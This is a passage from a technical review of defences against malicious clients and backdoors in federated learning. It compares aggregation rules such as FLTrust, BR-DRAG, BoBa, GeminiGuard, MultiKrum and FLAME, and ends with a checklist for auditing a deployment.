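An update at an angle of 90° or more to r gets a score of zero, which amounts to rejection. The rest get unequal weights, so here too the malicious updates' total weight is more informative than MAR. The method doesn't require an honest majority, because r doesn't come from the clients. Each round takes n comparisons instead of n(n − 1)/2, but adds one training run on the server.

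Trust scores can reduce an honest client's weight when its data differ from the server's. Suppose a client holds mostly images of a class that the server's data lack. If its update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with r, and a typical client's has 0.8, the unusual client gets an eighth of the typical client's weight. At −0.2 it gets no weight, so the model learns nothing from its data.

Studies by other groups disagree on how badly FLTrust does with non-IID clients. Ye and colleagues measured BSRs above 92%. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports BSRs of 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, compared with 4% to 9% for IID clients. Wang and colleagues, who designed the BoBa defence, tested four backdoor attacks on Fashion-MNIST, and FLTrust had a higher BSR than FedAvg under three of them. Their server held 60 images from only three of the ten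 classes. If FLTrust used the same images, their poor match with the clients' data may explain the result.

#### Correcting updates instead of down-weighting them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose a rule called BR-DRAG that also uses a reference r, but turns each update towards r instead of reducing its weight. Let xᵢ be the cosine between uᵢ and r. The server replaces uᵢ with

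vᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)(‖r‖/‖uᵢ‖)uᵢ + λᵢr, where λᵢ = c(1 − xᵢ),

and takes the plain average of the vᵢ. In the attack experiments c was 0.5, so λᵢ runs from 0 for an update that points along r to 1 for one that points the opposite way. The next table splits vᵢ into the part along r and the part at right angles to it, taking the length of r as 1:

| Cosine with r | FLTrust's score | BR-DRAG: part along r | BR-DRAG: part at right angles |
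|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The part along r is (1 + xᵢ²)/2, so it is at least half the length of r whatever the client sends. An honest client with rare data, at a cosine of 0, still contributes something of its own, whereas FLTrust would ignore it. But a malicious client can also contribute up to 0.65 at right angles to r. If 60% of the clients are malicious and all push the same way, they can move the average sideways by 0.39, while it still moves along r by at least 0.5. A backdoor could lie in that sideways direction, and none of the five attacks Xiao and colleagues tested was a backdoor.

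The BR-DRAG experiments used Dirichlet splits with parameters of 0.1 and 0.5, and 40 clients, of which ten took part in each round and 30% were malicious. BR-DRAG was more accurate than FedAvg, FLTrust and two rules based on the geometric median, and it still trained a model when 60% of clients were malicious. Two of the attacks were designed to evade distance-based rules, but neither assumed an attacker who knows that the server uses BR-DRAG.

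Some of this success may come from the server's own data. By default the server held 3,000 examples, while an average client in the CIFAR-10 test held about 1,250. A server with that much clean data could train a model by itself, but the experiments did not include such a model for comparison.

The comparison with FLTrust is also doubtful. BR-DRAG was 13.4 and 9.8 points more accurate in two CIFAR-10 tests, but the formula printed for the FLTrust baseline gives every client's update the direction of r, so a server that followed it would use the clients' updates only to decide how far to move. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues put FLTrust's trust score into BR-DRAG with the correct directions, and BR-DRAG's own correction still did better. But they apparently did not divide by the sum of the scores, so low scores would also have shortened the server's step.

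One experiment tested a poor match by removing three classes from the server's data. BR-DRAG lost accuracy but remained more accurate than FLTrust with complete data. The dataset is CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption, so the missing classes could be 3% or 30% of the total. The extra computation on the server took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as one client's local training on the same hardware.

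### Grouping clients by their data

BoBa, the method by Wang and colleagues, first uses the updates to estimate which classes each client holds, then compares each client only with others that hold some of the same classes.

The last layer of a classifier has one set of weights for each class. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class s is pₛ − yₛ, where pₛ is the predicted probability and yₛ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It is negative only for the correct class, so training raises the weights for that class and lowers the rest, provided that the inputs to the last layer are not negative. (They aren't in many common networks.) The server adds up the changes in each class's weights, and a large total suggests that the client has many examples of that class. The procedure is then:

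1. Mark the classes for which each client's total exceeds a threshold.
2. Form one group per class from the clients marked for it. A client may belong to several groups.
3. Remove clients from the larger groups until the groups are of similar size and each client belongs to a similar number of them.
4. Within each group, find every member's nearest neighbours, about half the group, and give each of those neighbours one vote.
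5. Turn the votes into weights and average the updates, after rescaling them all to the same length.

Counting votes instead of adding up similarities makes it harder for a few identical malicious updates to raise one another's scores. The server also excludes any client whose score in the previous round was below the median.

The weights in step 5 are proportional to e raised to the number of votes, so a client with three more votes than another gets about 20 times its weight. In the grouping that Wang and colleagues illustrate, each client belongs to five groups of about six and gets around 15 votes on average, so gaps of three votes are probably common. One or two clients could then supply most of the new model, much as with Krum.

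The accuracy results show no sign of this harm. On CIFAR-10, BoBa reached 70% to 72% under the four attacks, and FedAvg 68% to 69%. These were the BSRs, in percent, with five of 50 clients malicious and ten clients sampled per round:

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | FLTrust | BoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.0 | 100 | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| Alternate | 69.2 | 99.4 | 59.3 | 0.2 |
| DBA | 17.8 | 40.6 | 21.6 | 0.9 |
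| Sybil | 62.7 | 88.0 | 57.4 | 0.4 |

Krum was worse than no defence under every attack. BoBa's figures include only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, so a clean model would score close to zero. These figures aren't directly comparable with BSRs from studies that include every triggered image.

The client data in these tests may have been only slightly non-IID. At the default degree of 0.4, Wang and colleagues spread 60% of the data evenly, sorted the remaining 40% by label, cut it into 1,000 pieces and gave each client 20. If they assigned the pieces at random, a class made up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points. The Dirichlet split with α = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 12 or 24 points, depending on the convention. Wang and colleagues also tried other degrees and found no upward trend in BSR, but even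 a degree of 1 would give a standard deviation of only about 7 points under their scheme.

The backdoor tests also don't show how well BoBa works when the server is wrong about which classes each client held. The server's estimate was fully correct at every degree except 0.2, where it was 89% to 96% correct. Wang and colleagues ran the remaining tests at the default degree, where the estimate had no errors.

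The BoBa paper also tests attackers who know the method. In the Sybil attack, malicious clients send identical updates to look more similar, and the BSR stayed below 1%. In another test, malicious clients made themselves appear to hold data from every class. They gained no extra influence, because BoBa limits how many groups each client can join. Detection remained good as long as fewer than 30% of clients were malicious.

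BoBa reduces privacy because the server learns which classes each client holds. In a medical system, that could reveal which diseases a hospital treats. Comparing n clients in pairs also takes time on the order of n². For large systems, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting the clients at random into separate subgroups, which they say does not weaken security. But a small random subgroup can be at least half malicious by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server makes ten subgroups of ten, this will happen in about one of every four rounds.

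### Adding signals from inside the model

Two models can have similar weights and still process an image differently. GeminiGuard, by Lyu and colleagues, therefore checks both the weights and the activations, the numbers that a network's inner layers produce for a given input:

1. For each client, combine the model's weights with its total cosine similarity and total distance to the other models.
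2. Group the clients with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and choose the number of groups that separates them best. Reject any client that is too far from the centre of every group.
3. Run about 50 examples held by the server through each remaining model and record the activations of the inner layers.
4. Measure how much each model's activations differ from those of the others, and give models with smaller average differences a larger weight.

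Step 2 can keep several groups, whereas FLAME keeps only one, so a cluster of honest clients with unusual data can be accepted. But step 4 still compares each client with all the others and can reduce the weight of these clients. MAR and BAR can be used to measure the rejections in step 2 but not the weights in step 4.

Lyu and colleagues covered more kinds of non-IID data than the other studies of new methods. They used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, with ten per round. The table gives the range of BSRs over five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

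| Client data | FLTrust | FLAME | GeminiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 4.4–8.9 | 3.6–7.3 | 0.0–1.0 |
| Label groups, degree 0.3 | 7.1–10.6 | 7.6–9.6 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Dirichlet labels, 0.3 | 10.6–15.2 | 10.3–26.6 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Two classes per client | 12.9–18.9 | 11.3–52.1 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Noise added to images | 7.5–10.1 | 8.4–16.9 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Unequal amounts of data | 11.9–17.6 | 18.3–25.7 | 0.1–1.0 |

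GeminiGuard's BSRs are lower than one would expect even from a model with no backdoor. The study's clean CIFAR-10 models were 63% to 69% accurate, so if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would give the attacker's label to about 4% of images from other classes. The models may have rarely predicted that label by mistake, but the study doesn't report a clean model's BSR to confirm this.

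The experiments also don't show whether both checks are necessary. Lyu and colleagues varied the measures in the first check and the number of layers in the second, but never ran the method with either check removed. With only one layer in the second check, the BSR was still at most 2.2%.

The server's examples need not come from the same dataset as the clients'. When GeminiGuard used CIFAR-100 images to check models trained on CIFAR-10, the BSR under one attack rose only from 0.1–0.6% to 0.3–0.9%. This is more reassuring than the results for FLTrust, probably because GeminiGuard uses the examples only to compare the clients' models with one another and does not train on them.

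In another test, the attacker knew the method and tried to make both the weights and the activations of its models resemble those of honest clients' models. GeminiGuard sharply reduced this attack's success in all the non-IID settings tested. Its designers built the attack themselves, so someone more intent on breaking the method might find a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, GeminiGuard's server computation took 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as FedAvg's.

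### Replacing fixed selection with a robust loss

MultiKrum always accepts m updates, but with a robust loss the number accepted can depend on the updates. The server finds the vector v that minimises the sum of φ(‖uᵢ − v‖) over all clients, where φ limits the effect of distant updates. Using φ(x) = x²/2 instead would give the plain mean.

One option is the Huber loss, which grows as x²/2 up to a threshold τ and linearly beyond it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues show that minimising it is equivalent to centred clipping, an existing rule that limits each update's influence on v to at most τ. Distant updates still influence v, so the result is biased. In the original six-client round with τ = 0.4, the malicious update of 3.0 raises the result from the honest mean of 1.02 to 1.10.

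Their own rule uses a truncated-quadratic loss, which stays constant beyond τ, so a distant update has no pull at all:

1. Start from a guess v.
2. Find the updates within distance τ of v.
3. Add up their differences from v, divide by n, and move v by the result.
4. Repeat until v settles.

In the original round, v starts at the plain mean of 1.35 and converges to exactly 1.02. All five honest updates are then within τ of v, and the malicious one is outside it. MAR and BAR keep their usual meaning because each final update is either inside or outside that range. MAR is 0% and BAR is 100%, compared with a BAR of 80% for MultiKrum in the same round.

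The starting point can matter, however. With τ fixed at 0.4, a guess that starts at 3.0 stays there, because the malicious update is the only one within reach. The proof avoids this problem by using a larger τ when v is far from the honest mean:

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ)(D² + V),

where δ is the malicious share, D the distance from v to the honest mean, and V the honest variance. The server knows none of these, so Wang, Sheng and colleagues provide a way to estimate the spread. They also find that the rule remains robust if the server always assumes that about half of the clients are malicious. This caution has a cost for unusual honest clients. In the original round, the formula gives τ = 0.38 at the honest mean for the true share of one sixth, but only 0.17 for a share of one half, and the rule then accepts three of the five honest updates.

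In the round with more varied clients, the formula gives τ = 3.8, which is wide enough to include every update, so the rule returns 1.5, the same as FedAvg. Reducing τ to 2 removes the honest updates at −1 and 4 but keeps the malicious update at 3, as MultiKrum did. Wang, Sheng and colleagues report better results than competing rules in most of their own tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

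## How to choose settings and check a deployment

The right rule and settings depend on four facts about the system, which an operator can establish in this order:

1. How many clients report in each round. This number caps the f that MultiKrum can use.
2. How many of those clients could be malicious. Under random sampling the number changes every round, so f has to cover unlucky rounds as well as the average one.
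3. How different the clients' data are. On strongly non-IID data, either rule may do more harm than plain averaging.
4. Whether the server may see individual updates. If it may not, neither rule can run without costly encryption.

### How many malicious clients a round can contain

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 per round. The average round has one malicious client, so f = 2 looks cautious. But the number varies:

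| Malicious clients in the sample | Chance per round | Expected rounds out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 66 |
| 1 | 40.8% | 82 |
| 2 | 20.2% | 40 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 10 |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | 2 |

More than two malicious clients appear in 6% of rounds, or about 12 of 200. In those rounds, MultiKrum with f = 2 and m = 8 must accept at least one malicious update, because at most seven updates are honest. This failure cannot occur in experiments with exactly one malicious client per round, such as those by Zhuang and colleagues, so a test should sample clients the same way the real system does.

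*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for robust rules in general. Its guarantee holds only if every training round contains at most f malicious clients. In the extreme case, the server samples one client per round. If 10% of clients are malicious, the probability that it samples none of them in 200 rounds is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

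Larger samples quickly reduce the risk. For the same 100 clients, 10 of them malicious:

| Updates per round | f | More than f malicious, in one round | At least once in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6.0% | almost certain |
| 10 | 3 | 0.8% | 81% |
| 15 | 6 | 0.004% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| 23 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

With 10 updates, MultiKrum's condition n > 2f + 2 allows f = 3 at most, so no permitted setting is safe for the whole run. Increasing the number of updates to 23 allows f = 10, which covers every malicious client in the population.

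For populations of any size, Allouah and colleagues prove that a sample of n clients is large enough if

n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p))/D, where D = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

Here T is the number of rounds, p is the required probability that no round has more than f malicious clients, α = f/n, and β is the malicious share of the population. The formula requires β < α < 1/2. For T = 200, p = 0.99, β = 0.1 and α = 0.4, it gives 32 clients per round. By the exact calculation above, 15 clients with f = 6 are enough, so the formula is conservative.

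In their convergence bound, the error that remains after long training grows with f/n, the tolerated share of the sample, so a large f also weakens the guarantee. That share is 35% with f = 7 and 20 updates, but 10% if all 100 clients report and f = 10. The same error term contains σ²/K + ζ², where K is the number of local training steps, σ² the gradient noise and ζ² the difference between clients' data. With suitable step sizes, longer local training therefore reduces the effect of noise but not the effect of non-IID data.

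An error in the threshold can greatly change the result of such a calculation. *FedVal* (2023) considers 30 clients per round, 10% of clients malicious overall, and a defence that withstands up to 40% malicious clients in a round. It sums the probabilities of nine or more malicious clients, but 40% of 30 is 12, so the sum should start at 13. The chance that at least one of 1,000 rounds reaches the threshold is 87% for nine malicious clients and 0.2% for 13.

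#### What malicious share to assume

The calculation needs an estimate of the malicious share, which depends mainly on how easily an attacker can add clients. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) divide the literature into two groups. One assumes that the attacker takes over real devices, which is hard, so fewer than 1% of clients are malicious. The other assumes that the attacker registers fake clients, which is easy on a poorly protected system, so the share is above 10%.

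Suppose each round uses updates from ten clients drawn at random from a very large population, with f = 3. The chance that at least one of 200 rounds includes more than f malicious updates is 0.04% if 1% of the clients are malicious, and 92% if 10% are. Checking who may register as a client can therefore matter more than fine-tuning f.

Operators have few working systems to copy settings from. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated learning applications used in practice.

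### When only a few clients take part

A group of hospitals or banks may have fewer than ten members, all of which report in every round. Sampling is then not a problem, but the group may be too small for MultiKrum, which requires n ≥ 2f + 3. Tolerating one faulty member takes at least five hospitals, so four hospitals cannot use MultiKrum at all, and six cannot tolerate two faulty members.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules, including Krum and MultiKrum but not FLAME, on medical data collected by real institutions. The three datasets cover heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin-lesion images from six centres. Each institution took a turn as the attacker, for a total of 54,214 training runs. With four hospitals and one attacker, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and centred clipping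 meet their conditions on the number of clients relative to attackers. With two attackers among the four, no robust rule in the study meets its condition.

#### Who loses accuracy when everyone is honest

Malkani first measured what each rule costs when nobody attacks but the server still defends against one attacker. For the cancer data, the score is the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk. For the skin images, it is accuracy averaged over the classes:

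| Rule | Cancer: overall | Cancer: worst region | Skin: overall | Skin: worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.0 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| MultiKrum | 81.2 | 63.8 | 48.0 | 36.8 |
| Krum | 69.0 | 51.1 | 23.2 | 17.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 79.2 | 65.6 | 44.3 | 37.1 |

MultiKrum reduced performance only slightly on the cancer data. On the skin images, its overall score was only 1.6 points below FedAvg's, but the score for the worst-served centre fell by 7 points. MultiKrum accepted five of the six updates in each round, giving a BAR of 83%, but the one it rejected nearly always came from the same centre. That centre held 9.7% of the training images and had an influence of 0.00 on the model.

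The median and similar rules give less influence to whichever institution's updates lie furthest from the rest, and this is not always the smallest institution. On the heart data, every valid robust rule gave the least influence to the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. On the skin images, however, the median gave the largest centre about half of an equal share. Krum can give a small institution more influence than one might want. On the cancer data, it gave Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, 4.4 times an equal share by using its update in almost three quarters of rounds.

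#### Weighting by the amount of data

Hospitals often prefer to weight each update by the sender's number of patients, because larger datasets give less noisy updates. Weighting raised FedAvg's overall score on all three datasets, including by 5.2 points on the skin images. In a robust rule, however, weighting can let one member control the combined update.

The largest skin centre held 53.4% of the training images. A median weighted by data always returns that centre's update, because it has more than half of the total weight, and ignores the other five centres even when all six are honest. Malkani found that those five would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients by leaving. Weighting by data also changes the breakdown point from a share of the clients to a share of the data, so a single centre with most of the data can break the rule. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted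 median's score fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

MultiKrum avoids part of this problem if it selects updates by distance alone and applies weights only in the final average. But if it accepts the largest skin centre, which has 53.4% of the images, and drops only the one with 9.7%, the largest centre's weight in that average rises to 53.4/90.3 = 59%.

#### Separating the attack from the missing data

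When a large hospital turns malicious, the model loses that hospital's honest data as well as suffering the attack. Malkani separated the two effects with a control run in which the hospital is absent and all the others train on exactly the same batches as before. These were the changes in score, in points, when the largest skin centre attacked:

| Rule | From the missing data | From the attack |
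|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| MultiKrum | −13.5 | +2.0 |
| MultiKrum, weighted average | −17.5 | −1.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median, weighted | −11.4 | −25.1 |

All of the 11.5-point drop in MultiKrum's score came from the missing data, but without the control, an operator might conclude that the defence had failed. The gain of 2.0 points arises because MultiKrum accepts only four of the five honest updates in the control run. With the attacker present, it accepts five of six updates, so it uses all five honest ones if it rejects the attacker's.

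On the cancer data, no region held more than 28.6% of the patients. An attack by the largest region did 5.2 points of damage under MultiKrum with an unweighted final average, 7.7 under MultiKrum with a weighted one, and 18.8 under unweighted FedAvg. Weighting can therefore increase the damage even when no client holds a majority of the data.

These results come from linear models, including one trained on fixed features for the skin images, so larger networks may behave differently. The study also assumes that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully. Malkani recommends keeping weights out of the selection step and found that unweighted centred clipping had the best overall trade-off in these tests.

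### How different the data are

The server cannot observe the Dirichlet parameter α, but a pilot with trusted clients can estimate ζ², the variance that non-IID data add between honest updates. Each client trains twice from the same shared model, with its examples in a different random order. Half the average squared distance between a client's own two updates estimates the noise σ², and half the average squared distance between different clients' updates estimates σ² + ζ². If these average squared distances are 2 and 10, then σ² = 1 and ζ² = 4.

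The operator can then simulate clients from a public dataset and adjust α until their ratio of ζ² to σ² matches the measured one. The simulated clients need the same model, number of local steps and batch size as the real ones, because these all affect the ratio. The measurement is worth repeating late in training, when the part of the update that honest clients share may have shrunk.

#### What non-IID data can cost MultiKrum

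*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) compared MultiKrum with several other rules on strongly non-IID data. Al-Masri's own rule, also called FedTether, reduces the weight of updates only if they lie far outside the normal spread, and otherwise gives the same result as averaging weighted by each client's amount of data. The main tests used ten clients, all reporting in every round, with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.3. Each result is an average over five seeds, and the server ran MultiKrum with the true number of attackers.

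With three malicious clients, final accuracy in percent was:

| Data | Attack | FedAvg | MultiKrum | FedTether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Stealthy | 98.7 | 85.4 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Stealthy | 68.1 | 38.7 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Stealthy | 35.5 | 20.2 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reversed updates | 55.1 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large random noise | 9.4 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

Against large random noise, MultiKrum did as well as any rule tested, while FedAvg's model was useless. Under the stealthy attack, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones, MultiKrum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 29 points below FedAvg's. FedAvg included every malicious update at its ordinary weight, and they did limited harm. MultiKrum must therefore have lost accuracy by rejecting useful honest updates, by giving more weight to the malicious ones it accepted, or both. Al-Masri doesn't report acceptance rates, which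 would help separate these causes.

All these figures come from runs with attackers, so they do not measure how much MultiKrum hurts performance when every client is honest. The comparison favours FedTether in that none of the attacks was designed to evade it, but it also favours MultiKrum, which was given the number of attackers.

The paper's largest gap occurred with four malicious clients, when MultiKrum's accuracy fell to 14.8%, about 42 points below FedTether's. But ten updates allow f = 3 at most, so this result shows how MultiKrum performs outside its permitted range.

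A larger test had 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and sampled 20 per round. Under the stealthy attack, MultiKrum reached 22.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, compared with 61.2% for FedAvg. Al-Masri attributes the instability to the changing number of attackers per round, which the sampling calculation makes plausible. With 20 updates, f can be at most 8, and about 6% of rounds would contain more than eight malicious clients. If the server had set f to six, the average number of malicious clients per round, about 37% of rounds would have exceeded it.

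### When the server may not see individual updates

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose one client's value is 3 and another's is 5, and they agree on a secret random number, 7. The first sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the second sends 5 − 7 = −2. The server adds the two and gets the correct total, 8, without learning either value. FedAvg needs only that total, but MultiKrum and FLAME have to compare the two values.

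*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (Yordanov, 2025) describes a partial solution that keeps secure aggregation, in which clients attach a cryptographic proof that their update is no longer than a set limit. This bounds each client's influence, but it cannot distinguish a malicious update of normal length from an honest one.

#### Comparing encrypted updates

The full solution is to run the selection rule on hidden updates. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking shares that add up to the true value and sends one share to each of two servers. Neither share reveals anything by itself. Each server can add hidden numbers on its own, but the two must exchange messages to multiply them. The squared distance between two updates takes one multiplication per parameter. With 32 clients and a model of 11 million parameters, computing it for all 496 pairs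 of clients takes about 5.5 billion multiplications.

The FLAME paper implements a version of this kind, replacing HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN, which takes less computation to run on hidden numbers. For the paper's text model with 100 clients, one round took the servers about six hours.

ABBR, the framework by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the work of comparing updates by compressing them first. Both servers generate the same random matrix of +1s and −1s and multiply their shares by it. This requires only additions and subtractions, so the servers don't have to communicate. With 32 clients, the compression shortens each update from 11 million numbers to 2,332 and, with high probability, changes any squared distance by no more than about 10%. The servers select clients using these short versions, then average the accepted updates at full length.

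For the 11-million-parameter model, the server time per round, including set-up, was:

| Clients | MultiKrum, full length | MultiKrum, ABBR | FLAME, full length | FLAME, ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 931 s | 25 s | 1,082 s | 25 s |
| 32 | 14,845 s | 132 s | 14,840 s | 133 s |
| 128 | over 30,000 s | 876 s | over 30,000 s | 961 s |

Communication fell even more. With 32 clients, the two servers exchanged about 17,200 GB per round for full-length FLAME and 3.7 GB with ABBR.

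Compression can change which clients the rule accepts. An error of 10% is harmless when malicious updates lie far from honest ones, but it can matter on non-IID data, where malicious and honest updates may have nearly equal scores. With no attackers, ABBR lowered FLAME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.9% to 75.4%, and using 3,084 numbers per update instead of 1,599 raised it to 76.9%. Most of the other combinations lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Under attack, accuracy and BSR were close to those of the uncompressed rules.

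Zhang and colleagues ran these robustness tests without encryption to save time. If an accepted update is longer than the median, ABBR also shortens it to the length of the shortest update. The original MultiKrum has no such step, so a BSR measured with ABBR's version does not apply to it.

#### Trusting the two servers

ABBR's privacy depends on its two servers following the protocol and not colluding. If they collude, they can add their shares and recover every update, so a different organisation would need to run each server.

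Yordanov implemented FLAME with stronger protection that holds even if a server departs from the protocol. With 50 clients and a very small model of 100,000 parameters, one round took 55 seconds and used 8.3 GB of communication on a single computer with a simulated network. Computing the cosine distances took 41 of those seconds. The only preprocessing listed in the published breakdown is generating FLAME's noise, so these times may leave out the kind of set-up work that accounts for most of the full-length times above.

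Yordanov also tried revealing the lengths of the updates and the angles between them, which simplifies clustering and clipping. This saved only about two seconds in the 50-client test, because the servers still had to compute the angles first. Yordanov concludes that the saving does not justify the leak, since someone who knows all the lengths and angles can work out which clients hold similar data and track them from round to round.

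### An audit before deployment

Auditors need to know which clients the rule accepted, so an encrypted system must reveal at least those decisions. They also need to keep the records that should accompany any published acceptance rate.

#### Run the rule with no attackers

The first check is to run the chosen rule and FedAvg on trusted or simulated clients, using the same seeds. MultiKrum should use the same f as in deployment, because with f = 0 it would accept every update. The difference in main-task accuracy between the two runs shows how much accuracy the defence loses when nobody attacks.

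#### Count acceptances for each client

An overall BAR can hide a client that the rule almost never accepts, as it did on the skin images. Suppose the server samples 20 of 100 clients for 200 rounds, with f = 7 and m = 13. Each client takes part about 40 times, and if MultiKrum were equally likely to accept every client, it would accept each about 26 times. The chance that it accepts a particular client in 15 or fewer of those 40 times is then about 1 in 2,800. Even one such client among 100 is a sign that the rule is rejecting that client's kind of data.

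The operator should count separately for the early, middle and late parts of training. The rule may accept a client at first and reject it later, as the shared part of the honest updates shrinks.

#### Measure accuracy for each group

Clients can test the shared model on data they set aside and return only their accuracy. The operator then compares the results by hospital, region, device type or class, whichever matters to users. The pilot is the best time for this check because malicious clients in a live system could lie about their accuracy.

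Tests with attackers should include the same comparison. On Malkani's heart data, one stealthy attack lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points with median aggregation but hardly changed it with FedAvg.

#### Vary f and the degree of non-IID data

The next step is to plant malicious clients in the simulation and let random sampling determine how many appear in each round. With 20 updates per round, a manageable test of MultiKrum uses f = 5, 6, 7 and 8, three degrees of skew and five seeds, or 60 runs for each attack. FedAvg and FLAME have no f, so each needs only 15 runs per attack. The three degrees of skew should be IID data, the level estimated in the pilot and a clearly higher level. Some planted clients should poison only a small part of their data, because light poisoning is harder to detect.

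If MAR rises sharply when f is lowered by one, the chosen f leaves no margin for underestimating the number of attackers. If accuracy or MAR changes sharply between the estimated skew and the next level up, a small error in the pilot could make the defence fail in use. A control run without the malicious clients shows how much of any accuracy loss comes from losing those clients' honest data.

#### When to stop

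The operator should not deploy MultiKrum if its MAR reaches the chance level A/n at the estimated skew (65% when it accepts 13 of 20 updates), because it has no later stage to reduce the damage. FLAME has later stages, so if its MAR is high, the operator should check its BSR. If the BSR is no lower than FedAvg's under the same attack, the operator should not deploy FLAME.

A bad result in the run without attackers is also reason enough to stop. If the rule keeps rejecting a group of honest clients, and the shared model works no better for them than one the group could train alone, they are revealing information about their data for no benefit. One of the alternatives for non-IID clients may suit them better, but it has to pass the same audit.
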